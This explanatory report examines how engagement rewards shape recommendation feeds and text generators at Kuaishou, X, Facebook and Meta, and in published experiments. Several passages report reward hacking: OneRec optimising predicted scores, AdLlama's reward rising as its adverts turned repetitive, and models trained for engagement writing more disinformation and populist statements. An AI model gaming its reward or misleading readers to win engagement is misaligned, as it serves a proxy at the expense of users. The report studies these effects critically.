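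When the engineers checked the five most probable of the 128 codes, those five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. When the engineers checked five codes at random instead, overall validity reached 95% and stayed there. Time spent in the app rose by 0.13%.

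Kuaishou used the third reward, which the team calls the "specific industrial reward", to limit viral content farms. These accounts produce large numbers of clips of uneven quality, cut or copied from other people's videos. Without a separate filter, OneRec showed their videos significantly more often than the old system had. The engineers set a maximum share for such videos, and whenever the model exceeded it, they multiplied the videos' P-Scores by a number below 1. Exposure to content farms fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady.

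A reward built from predicted engagement had thus favoured material that the company considered bad for the service, and showing less of it did not measurably reduce engagement. But the correction depended on someone at Kuaishou noticing the problem and being able to label the videos. The report does not give the maximum share or the size of the penalty.

### What the first version gained

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and in a second app, Kuaishou Lite. Time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite when the reward model was also used at serving time to choose among the videos OneRec had generated. The generator alone, even after RL, only matched the old system on time spent and did worse on likes and comments.

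| Change against the control group | Generator alone | With reward-model selection | With selection, control group without cached results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.20% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% | +0.55% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% | +0.88% |
| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | −2.64% | +1.49% | −1.71% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −1.56% | +5.27% | +3.18% |
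| Comments, Kuaishou Lite | −2.23% | +3.20% | +0.60% |

The last column comes from an appendix to the *OneRec Technical Report*. At busy times, Kuaishou saves computing power by showing people cached recommendations from their earlier requests. OneRec replaced only this cached part of the feed, so some of its advantage came from serving fresh recommendations. When the control group always received fresh recommendations from the old system, OneRec's gain in time spent was less than half as large on both apps, and likes on Kuaishou Lite were lower than in the control group.

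Seven-day "lifetime", the company's retention measure, rose by 0.05% and 0.08% against the ordinary control group, and by 0.03% and 0.02% against the fresh control group. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.01% as statistically significant on this measure.

### The second version: ranking people's real viewing

By its second version, OneRec was serving about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests, so the company had plenty of data on how people responded to the feeds the system generated. The engineers could now use real viewing as the reward instead of a model's prediction. They chose playing time because every video shown produces some, and because it correlates closely with time in the app and retention.

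Raw playing time favours long videos. Forty-five seconds of a three-minute report counts for more than all of a twenty-second clip, even if the viewer gave up on the report and loved the clip. The new reward therefore compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. It groups videos by length, with wider groups for longer videos, and scores each viewing by the share of the user's past viewings in that group that lasted no longer. Videos with scores in the top quarter of their training batch earn +1, those on which the user pressed "dislike" earn −1, and all others earn 0.

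Suppose a user has watched eight clips, each 16 to 32 seconds long, for 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 20 and 24 seconds, and four videos, each about two to four minutes long, for 15, 40, 70 and 160 seconds. Suppose also that the top quarter of the batch begins just above 0.80.

| New video | Length | Watched for | Share of comparable viewings no longer than this | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance clip | 24 s | 22 s | 7 of 8 = 0.875 | +1 |
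| News report | 180 s | 45 s | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 0 |
| Prank, then "dislike" | 20 s | 20 s | 7 of 8 = 0.875 | −1 |
| Clip skipped at once | 30 s | 2 s | 0 of 8 = 0 | 0 |

The user watched the news report longest, but it gets a reward of 0. The skipped clip also gets 0, as does a video watched for an average length of time, so only a tap on "dislike" counts against a video. Likes, comments and follows don't add to the reward. The best quarter of each batch gets +1 however good or bad those videos are, so the reward would change little if every video in the feed became worse.

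The training rule is simpler than the name "reinforcement learning" suggests, and amounts to imitating the best-watched quarter of videos. Unlike YouTube's engineers, Kuaishou's had no estimate of how likely the older pipeline had been to show each video, so they used OneRec's current probability instead. This sets the importance weight to 1, which makes the update for a rewarded video from the old logs the same as in ordinary supervised training.

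Disliked videos needed a separate fix. In the usual rule, the push against a video is proportional to 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is its current probability. A disliked video with a probability of 0.001 would get a push of 1,000, although its probability can hardly fall further, and such large pushes can wreck the model. The second version uses 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) for disliked videos, which gives a push of about 1 in this example.

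### More watching, and what happened to comments

The engineers ran two sets of live tests with a small model, always against the first version of OneRec. The first set compared training only on the older pipeline's logs with training that included OneRec's own output. The second compared three sources of reward: a reward model as in version 1, direct feedback from viewing, and a hybrid of both. These are the results for the main app:

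| Change against version 1 | Feedback, older logs only | Feedback, with OneRec's own output | Reward model | Feedback, with own output (second test) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
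| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Shares | −2.162% | +3.426% | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

Training on the older logs with the watch-time reward made people watch for longer, but they watched fewer videos, shared less and commented about 5% less. When OneRec's own output was added to the training data, all three measures rose instead, and watch time rose by a smaller amount. The pattern was the same on Kuaishou Lite, where the change in comments went from −4.860% to +5.067%.

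The team sees this as the model improving itself by learning from the results of its own choices. Another possible explanation is that OneRec's earlier output had already been shaped by training and selection with the P-Score, which rewards likes and comments as well as watching. The best-watched quarter of that output may have included more videos that people wanted to comment on. If so, the old reward was still influencing the new model through its training data, and the benefit might fade as later versions learn from feeds that were never selected for comments.

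The second and fourth columns show two tests of the same design, yet comments rose by 6.392% in one and 0.944% in the other. The team gives no margins of error. A fall of 5% on both apps is probably real, but differences of a few points in comments or shares could easily be noise.

For the same reason, the three rewards in the second set of tests cannot be ranked by time in the app. The team writes that direct feedback tends to favour this measure, but it led the reward model by only 0.03 percentage points on the main app and 0.05 on Kuaishou Lite. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a later Kuaishou test with about 20 million users in each group, and its margin of error for total time in the app was still about 0.08 points either way. Comments differed far more, rising 15.472% with the reward model and 0.944% with direct feedback. The hybrid gave nearly the same time in the app as either method and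 most of the extra likes and comments, but watch time on Kuaishou Lite fell by 0.398%.

The reward-model version also differed from version 1 mainly in its architecture. Version 1 used almost 98% of its computation to process the user's history, and the redesign cut total computation by 94% at the same model size. The redesigned model increased time spent by 0.269% with the old kind of reward, so most of the 0.299% increase with direct feedback probably comes from the redesign too.

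Kuaishou chose to use only direct feedback for the full-size second version, to keep the system simple. Over a week on 5% of traffic, time in the app rose by a further 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, and comments rose by about 5% on both. Seven-day lifetime rose by 0.069% and 0.034%, respectively.

Those users still received most of their feed from the older pipeline. In a separate group of 1%, OneRec-V2 handled every request, and the side effects were much larger. Comments rose by 29.2% on the main app and 17.0% on Kuaishou Lite. Views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%, and "cluster density" (undefined in the report, but presumably a measure of how alike the recommended videos are) rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. The team calls this "a critical challenge". New videos have little viewing history, so a model that learns from past viewing has little basis for suggesting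 them. For someone posting on Kuaishou without an established audience, a fall of this size would matter far more than half a per cent of extra time in the app, and the test on 5% of traffic did not show it.

### Does direct feedback prevent reward hacking?

The second version's engineers argue that defining the reward by user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking", a problem they had seen in version 1. To study RL in isolation, they had trained version 1 on a single reward, the predicted chance that a user would properly view a video. One variant learned from videos generated by the pre-trained model, and another from videos generated by the model as it improved. The second variant scored 5.61% higher on the predicted chance of viewing, but real watch time rose only 0.79% and time in the app 0.04%. The team attributed this gap to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

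Another company's test fits this account. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), RL improved some of the reward model's scores but did not significantly change engagement on the live service. A later version, which used RL only where the reward model appeared reliable, significantly raised one count of item views, by 0.43%. The two tests ran in different weeks of March, so they can only be compared loosely.

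Direct feedback does avoid this kind of failure, because it records what the person watched instead of predicting it. A reward model's prediction of whether someone will watch a video can be wrong, and RL tends to find the videos for which it is most wrong.

But watch time is an imperfect proxy for what people want to see, since they can watch videos they later wish they hadn't. If someone sits through a clip because it withholds its ending until the last second, and doesn't press "dislike", the clip gets +1. Kuaishou corrects for video length because playing time alone can mislead, but this removes only the error caused by length.

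In Kuaishou's own experiments, too, watch time rose while other measures of engagement fell. When the engineers trained version 1 on predicted viewing, one of the best configurations raised watch time by 5.73% over the old recommender but reduced the number of videos people viewed by 15.49%. Most of that fall occurred even without RL, which increased it from 12.75% to 15.49%. The team warned that a rise in time "does not necessarily indicate a high-quality recommendation". Version 2 used real viewing instead of predictions, and on the older logs watch time again rose while comments, shares and the number of videos viewed fell.

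These results show that a feed can do better on its reward while other signs of interest get worse, even when the reward comes straight from users. So the claim holds for errors in a reward model but not for reward hacking in general. The results don't prove that users were worse off, because fewer and longer viewings could mean that people found what they wanted, and a drop in comments could mean fewer arguments. The engineers write in their conclusion that they have linked short-term watching to "long-term satisfaction", but their evidence is the small rise in seven-day lifetime, and neither report includes a survey of users. They also concede that fixed rules still connect short-term and long-term returns, and that the model does not optimise long-term value directly.

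### Later versions in 2026

Kuaishou has since changed the search for codes and the rewards. *PROMISE* adds a model that scores partly finished codes, so the search can drop a poor branch early. This raised total time in the app by 0.121% on Kuaishou (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.20%) and 0.131% on Kuaishou Lite. *HGenPush* (2026) applies the generative approach to push notifications, and its first version raised daily active users by 0.126%.

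*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest change to the main design. It keeps a general generator and adds small specialised ones for watch time, shares and new videos, each with a fixed quota of the candidates. Only the watch-time generator uses RL. Its reward is the viewing time minus the user's average, divided by the standard deviation of that user's viewing times. If a user averages 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, a viewing of 35 seconds earns +1.5 and one of 5 seconds earns −1.5. Unlike the reward in version 2, this one counts a quick skip against a video, but it no longer groups videos by length.

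Tests on stored data show why the engineers separated the goals. Each generator had 512 guesses at which videos people went on to watch or like. The watch-time generator found videos that accounted for 20.4% of later watch time, compared with 19.2% for the general generator. But it found only 11.4% of the videos that people liked, compared with 13.2%. Ordinary supervised training on videos watched for more than 12 seconds reached 20.0% of watch time, so RL added only 0.4 percentage points. Training also had to penalise the RL generator for straying from the general one. Without that penalty, its accuracy and its share of valid codes collapsed.

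In a seven-day test on Kwai in Brazil, the combined system raised time in the app by 0.37% per device, the number of users still active after a week by 0.19% and a measure of exposure for new videos by 2.09%, compared with a single-generator OneRec. The quota for new videos increased their exposure, but by far less than version 2 had reduced it when that version ran the whole feed. Generated candidates made up 57% of what people saw in this part of Kwai, but separate ranking and re-ranking models still ordered them, so a single model had not replaced the whole recommendation chain.

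The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from an open language model, learns Kuaishou's video codes alongside ordinary text, and writes out its reasoning about a user's interests before it recommends anything. At first, reasoning made its recommendations less accurate. In a test on short videos with 64 guesses allowed, the model named at least one video that the user went on to engage with in 0.71% of cases when it reasoned first and 1.33% when it answered directly. After RL and further training on its best outputs, it scored 2.41% with reasoning and 2.08% without. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model working from written descriptions of the videos, scored 0.24%.

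OneReason is too slow to run while a user waits, so Kuaishou computes its results in advance and stores them. In the company's ten-day test on adverts for local services, OneReason raised revenue by 8.2%.

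## Published code and internal documents: what X and Facebook told their feeds to maximise

Kuaishou's reports explain how its rewards work but omit many of the numbers used to calculate them. Some of the equivalent numbers for X and Facebook are public. X published its own, and Facebook's came out in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave a large collection of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the US Congress.

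### X's weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) found that the code lacked key parameters, feature sets and the trained models. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, spotted the most informative part, a text file that listed the weights in the ranking score.

In January 2026 X published a different system, built around a ranker called Phoenix, and expanded the release in May. The official copy is on the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. X did not add the weights until 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). The table compares them with the 2023 figures in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *How Twitter's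 Algorithm Really Works*.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote, or share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | "Not interested" −43.2, block −31.2, mute −58.8 |
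| Report | −369 | −234 |

CSMaP says a reply counted as much as 27 reposts in 2023, but a weight of 13.5 makes it equal to 27 likes. CSMaP either confused reposts with likes or used another version of the file.

Likes and reposts have the same weights in both releases, which makes the other weights easier to compare. The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to ten times. In 2023, a reply that the author engaged with counted for 150 times as much as a like. That weight favours conversation, whether the author is answering questions or arguing with critics. The list of predicted actions that X published in May 2026 does not include this kind of reply. Comparisons between the releases are still rough, because a new model makes the predictions and its probabilities may be higher or lower than the old one's.

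### Does Phoenix read the posts?

The 2023 system relied on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand, according to the newsletter helloai. X writes that it has now "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This describes how Phoenix predicts what users will do, but engineers still decide how much each action counts. Machine Learning At Scale, another newsletter, found an engineer-tuned weighted sum of 22 actions in the May code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, puts the number of predictions at about sixty.

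Phoenix finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by comparing an embedding of the user's history with embeddings of the posts. A separate store, Thunder, supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Phoenix then ranks a few thousand candidates and keeps 50. The user gets 35 of these, and the rest replace any that later safety checks remove.

The ranker starts with the identifiers of users and posts. X has too many of both to give each one its own row in a table of learned numbers, so the software uses several hash functions, fixed rules that each convert an identifier into a row number. Two posts may share a row under one rule but rarely under all of them, so the combination of rows still distinguishes them. Training fills the rows with values that help predict people's reactions, and the transformer combines those values with the user's past likes, replies and shares.

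X's description suggests that its ranker learns from who engaged with what and does not process the text of posts. X says the system "relies entirely" on learning relevance from sequences of engagement. The live ranker could still use post content indirectly, because Grox, the service that processes content, can produce embeddings that a ranker could take as inputs. However, X does not list ranking among Grox's uses.

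Content labels can still determine whether a post is shown at all. After ranking, a visibility system allows each post, hides it behind a warning or drops it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author. One uses a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which means more false alarms. A wrongly flagged post can disappear from non-followers' feeds while followers still see and like it, so the author may notice only a drop in new readers.

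Phoenix can learn from past replies alone that people with a certain history often reply to a certain kind of author, so it can promote a provocative post without understanding it. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to an academic audit of the feed. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to the "ragebait" people saw and wrote that the company had known people who replied angrily were shown more of it.

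### What the weights can and cannot tell

The weights in X's code apply to one viewer's predicted actions, not to the likes and reports a post has already received. Soon after the August release, people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day. Antipov relays their explanation that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score.

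That remark allows a rough calculation. If the average probability of a like is *p*, the like term adds 0.5*p*. The average probability of a report is below *p*/1,000, so the report term subtracts less than 0.234*p* on average, which is less than half of what the like term adds. For the few viewers who are likely to report a post, the report term can still outweigh everything else.

How much shares add to a post's score also depends on how likely users are to share it. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but few people copy links. If a user is a hundred times less likely to copy a post's link than to like it, the like contributes more to the score. Social Media Today, drawing on the work of the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, cited the weight to conclude that the algorithm is "primarily focused on driving shares", but the weight alone doesn't show this.

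Viewing time may matter more than its small weight suggests. The code gives a weight of zero to the prediction that a user will pause on a post, and 0.004 to each second they are predicted to spend on it. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the post's score, as much as an 8% chance of a like. Since people engage with so few of the posts they see, predicted viewing time could easily add more to an ordinary post's score than the predicted chance of a like. How much this changes the order of posts depends on how widely predicted viewing time varies between them and on how X scales the predictions, which can't be worked out from the weights alone.

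All these terms concern one viewer's response to one post. X's descriptions of Phoenix include no reward summed over a session or over weeks, so the ranking is myopic, although a predicted follow gives some weight to future engagement. The closest thing to learning by trial and error is an optional bandit algorithm for posts by little-known authors, which is off by default.

### Adjustments after the sum

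Several rules then change the score. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth 34%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts by authors the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below all other posts. One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about fifteenth place. The last step accepts somewhat lower scores to make neighbouring posts less alike.

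X also documents one change from start to finish, and it is the company's answer to the ragebait problem. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post by either of them rises from 5 to 20. Bier described this as a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the existing 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Three invented posts show the effect:

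| | Like | Reply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's provocation | 0.02 | 0.03 | (0.01 + 0.15) × 0.75 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| A friend's provocation | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 | 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 |

The photograph now ranks above the stranger's provocation, as X intended. But the friend's provocation gains the most, because the boost still favours posts that draw replies, whether friendly or angry. People may quarrel less with friends than with strangers, in which case the change would help on balance. Bier wrote that the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter noticed no such improvement, though one person's feed is weak evidence.

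### From code to conclusions

The August release is fairly firm evidence that X chose to reward replies regardless of their tone, to penalise posts that users were predicted to report, and later to favour conversation between friends. It is a much better record of intent than the January version. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) reports researchers' view that the January version was of little use for understanding how X works.

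The published code cannot reproduce anybody's feed. X added the code that trains and runs the production version of Phoenix, but with synthetic data and smaller configurations for outsiders to try. In May it had already released a trained "mini" model with two transformer layers. Neither release includes the full-size trained model or the records of user behaviour it was trained on. These matter more than the code, as Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2023 release, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

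The move to a single large model has also made some kinds of bias harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier versions of the code revealed special treatment of Elon Musk's posts and separate measurements for Republican and Democratic ones. Anyone could search for those lines and argue about whether they affected the feed. A preference that Phoenix learned from its training data would be spread over millions of parameters, and people could detect it only by testing the model's output.

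Readers of the code must also trust that X runs what it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this. Even if the published code matches what X runs, it goes out of date quickly, and some settings differ between experimental groups of users. On 20 October Musk announced two more changes, meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

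### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook had run into the problem with replies years earlier. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and articles from businesses, and said the change was meant to improve users' wellbeing. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, in *The Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), found a second motive in leaked documents. Users had been commenting and sharing less through 2017, and staff feared that they would eventually stop using Facebook.

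The company measured the new goal in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a comment or reshare that Facebook classed as significant earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the total according to how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, a significant comment earned the same 30 points whether it was friendly or hostile.

Facebook's researchers soon warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

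These accounts show what the parties believed and reported, and Facebook's staff took them seriously enough to circulate them. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed politics, because a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output. A comparison of posts by many parties before and after January 2018 would be more convincing, though researchers would still have to separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other political events that year.

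The documents give more detail about what happened when Facebook changed individual terms. One part of the formula favoured posts predicted to pass through long chains of reshares. In reinforcement learning terms, this gave a post credit for engagement several steps later, though Facebook used ordinary prediction models to do it. Staff connected this part with misinformation, and early tests suggested that weakening it for posts on politics and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of healthy conversation.

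*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, *The Washington Post*, 2021) traces how Facebook changed the weight of the angry-face reaction. From 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. It cut the weight to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook later lowered the weight to one and a half likes. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each.

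Facebook's data scientists found that after the last cut, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. This is stronger evidence than the 2019 finding, which only showed that anger and bad content tend to occur together. Kuaishou similarly reduced the exposure of content farms with a penalty that did not measurably reduce watch time. But Facebook's data scientists measured what appeared in feeds, and did not show that users became less hostile to their political opponents.

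Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company watches for this and tries to reduce it. Lever's point is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook alone for polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that particular weights increased the bad content in people's feeds.

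The leaked documents are biased. Haugen chose what to copy, and the staff who wrote the most striking memos were often trying to persuade managers to change course. Studies that found nothing wrong may have attracted less attention inside the company and from reporters. The weights and the dates of the changes are less affected because they record decisions rather than opinions. For the present feed, outsiders have mainly Meta's own description of a system that considers "thousands of 'signals'" to predict what each person will find most interesting. Readers can't use that description to calculate how many likes a comment is worth, as they can with the leaked points.

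### Time spent and compulsive use

Lawsuits and regulators have revealed further documents, mostly about time spent and habit. In October 2024 NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published details from a complaint against TikTok that Kentucky's attorney general had failed to redact properly. According to TikTok's own research, a user is likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos, which the state's investigators calculated could take under 35 minutes. TikTok had also tested a prompt that appears after an hour of use, and teenagers' average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

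The result for the prompt is an internal measurement. It is damaging because it suggests that a reminder does very little while the feed stays the same. The claim that TikTok deliberately made children addicted is the state's allegation. The figure of 260 videos falls somewhere between the two, because it describes when a habit tends to form, but people also form habits around services they value.

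In February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings. Preliminary findings carry more weight than a complaint, but the Commission issues them before the company has made its full defence, and they are not a final decision.

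The firmest evidence on Meta comes from Zuckerberg's testimony that month in a Los Angeles trial over harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer produced emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg accepted that Meta used to have such goals but said it had since changed its approach. The role of those goals in later years is disputed.

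In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and decided that the design of the two services was a substantial factor in harm to one person. Both companies disputed the verdict. The jury was not asked to separate the effect of the ranking target from the effects of autoplay, notifications or beauty filters, so the verdict is little evidence of how a feed trained on a different reward would have affected the same user.

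In a federal court filing that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs described a study that Meta began in 2020. They wrote that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the project and kept the result to itself. Meta agrees that the study took place but said it stopped because the method was flawed. Whether the study showed harm depends on details such as how Meta chose the participants and whether they knew what result to expect.

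Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, but it agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when almost all the US state attorneys general confronted it (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). The agreement shows that Meta could make the changes, but it doesn't establish that the old settings caused the harm the states alleged.

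X's ranking is also under European scrutiny. In January 2026 the Commission widened an existing investigation to cover the risks of X's recommender, including its move to a Grok-based system, but made no finding on those risks at that point. In a related decision in December 2025, it had fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers need such data to find out which posts a published formula actually shows people.

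## Experiments with language models trained to write posts and adverts that get engagement

A company can also train a language model to write posts or adverts that get engagement. The model writes several versions of a text, and the service shows them to people and records which versions get more clicks or likes. Engineers use those records to train a reward model that scores new texts. RL then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring wording, and the company can repeat the process with the new texts.

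Experiments often change parts of this loop. A second language model may replace the human readers, which costs little and exposes nobody to harmful text. Engineers may also leave out the reward model and train the writing model directly on pairs of texts, making it more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the other. Researchers call this preference training.

### Meta's advert writer

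Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new wordings to people placing adverts on Facebook. A bookshop owner might type a line inviting people in at the weekend, get several rewrites and choose up to five versions to run. Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

The tool's early models imitated examples of good advertising copy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement, AdLlama, which Meta trained on click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. The training data came from advertisers who had tested several hand-written texts with the same image and target audience. The engineers compiled about 7 million pairs of these texts, each text with at least 2,000 views, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

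The reward model gives each text a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

*P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))*

If text 1 scores half a point more than text 2, the reward model gives it a 62% chance of getting the higher click-through rate. On pairs it had not seen before, the model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It therefore missed most of what makes one advert beat another but, as in ranking, small advantages add up.

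Meta then trained the writer with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, to maximise:

*reward − β × drift from the original model − α × length*

The drift penalty keeps the writing close to what the model produced before RL. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write longer and longer adverts. Even with both penalties, the reward score kept rising after the text had started to become repetitive or irrelevant, the same kind of reward hacking that Kuaishou saw in its ranking. The engineers therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the model.

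For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so RL very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Before adjusting for the advertisers' past performance and other characteristics, the difference was 13%.

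The advertisers with AdLlama created no more adverts than the others, but they ran 18.5% more variations of them. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of variations rather than from better wording.

AdLlama was trained in a single round on old adverts that people had written. Clicks on its own adverts were not used to train it further, and an advertiser had to approve each text before it was shown. The test measured clicks, views and the number of adverts and variations, so it can't show whether the new wording was more exaggerated or misleading than the old.

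### Posts written for simulated readers

El and Zou (2025) looked for this kind of side effect in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that would beat a competitor's. For the social media task, each model wrote two posts based on a news article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different biographies, who commented on both posts and chose the one they preferred.

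The basic training method was rejection fine-tuning, which discards the losing post and trains the model to reproduce the winning post and the reasoning the model wrote before it. It uses no reward model or policy gradient, so it is closer to how OneRec's second version imitates the best-watched quarter of videos than to Meta's PPO. A variant called text feedback also trains the model to predict the readers' comments. Each model made one pass through the training data, with 1,024 articles.

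El and Zou report a "7.5% engagement boost" with 188.6% more disinformation. The boost means that Qwen, trained with text feedback, won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained version, 7.5 points more than an even split. It does not measure clicks or likes. The increase in disinformation is relative to a small starting number. GPT-4o checked the posts against the articles and flagged 1.66% of them before training and 4.79% afterwards, or about 17 and 49 posts out of 1,024.

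Llama's posts moved the other way, from 7.78% flagged to 5.53%. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of biographies. These are the results for posts after training with text feedback:

| | Qwen, biographies | Llama, biographies | Qwen, demographic profiles | Llama, demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained version | 57.5% | 52.4% | 55.7% | 55.8% |
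| Change in posts with disinformation | +189% | −29% | +77% | −3% |
| Change in posts encouraging harmful behaviour | +16% | +40% | −4% | +2% |

Engagement rose in all four cases, but disinformation rose only for Qwen. The 16% increase in harmful encouragement amounts to fewer than three extra posts. The margins of error come from repeating GPT-4o's check three times, so they leave out variation between training runs. Some of the disinformation was also rather mild. In El and Zou's example, a post about a bombing in Quetta gives the death toll as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78. The figure is false, and the model had instructions to stay truthful, but it could as easily be a mistake that the readers didn't mind as an invention that persuaded them.

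The results for election statements are more consistent and more relevant to political hostility. Populist rhetoric, such as presenting the other side as an enemy attacking the Constitution, increased with both models, both training methods and both kinds of audience, by 6% to 25% in relative terms. For instance, with text feedback and the biographical readers, the share of Qwen's statements that GPT-4o classed as populist rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. Disinformation rose by 22% to 27% with the biographical readers but did not rise on average with the demographic ones.

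The abstract pairs election results from two different models, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

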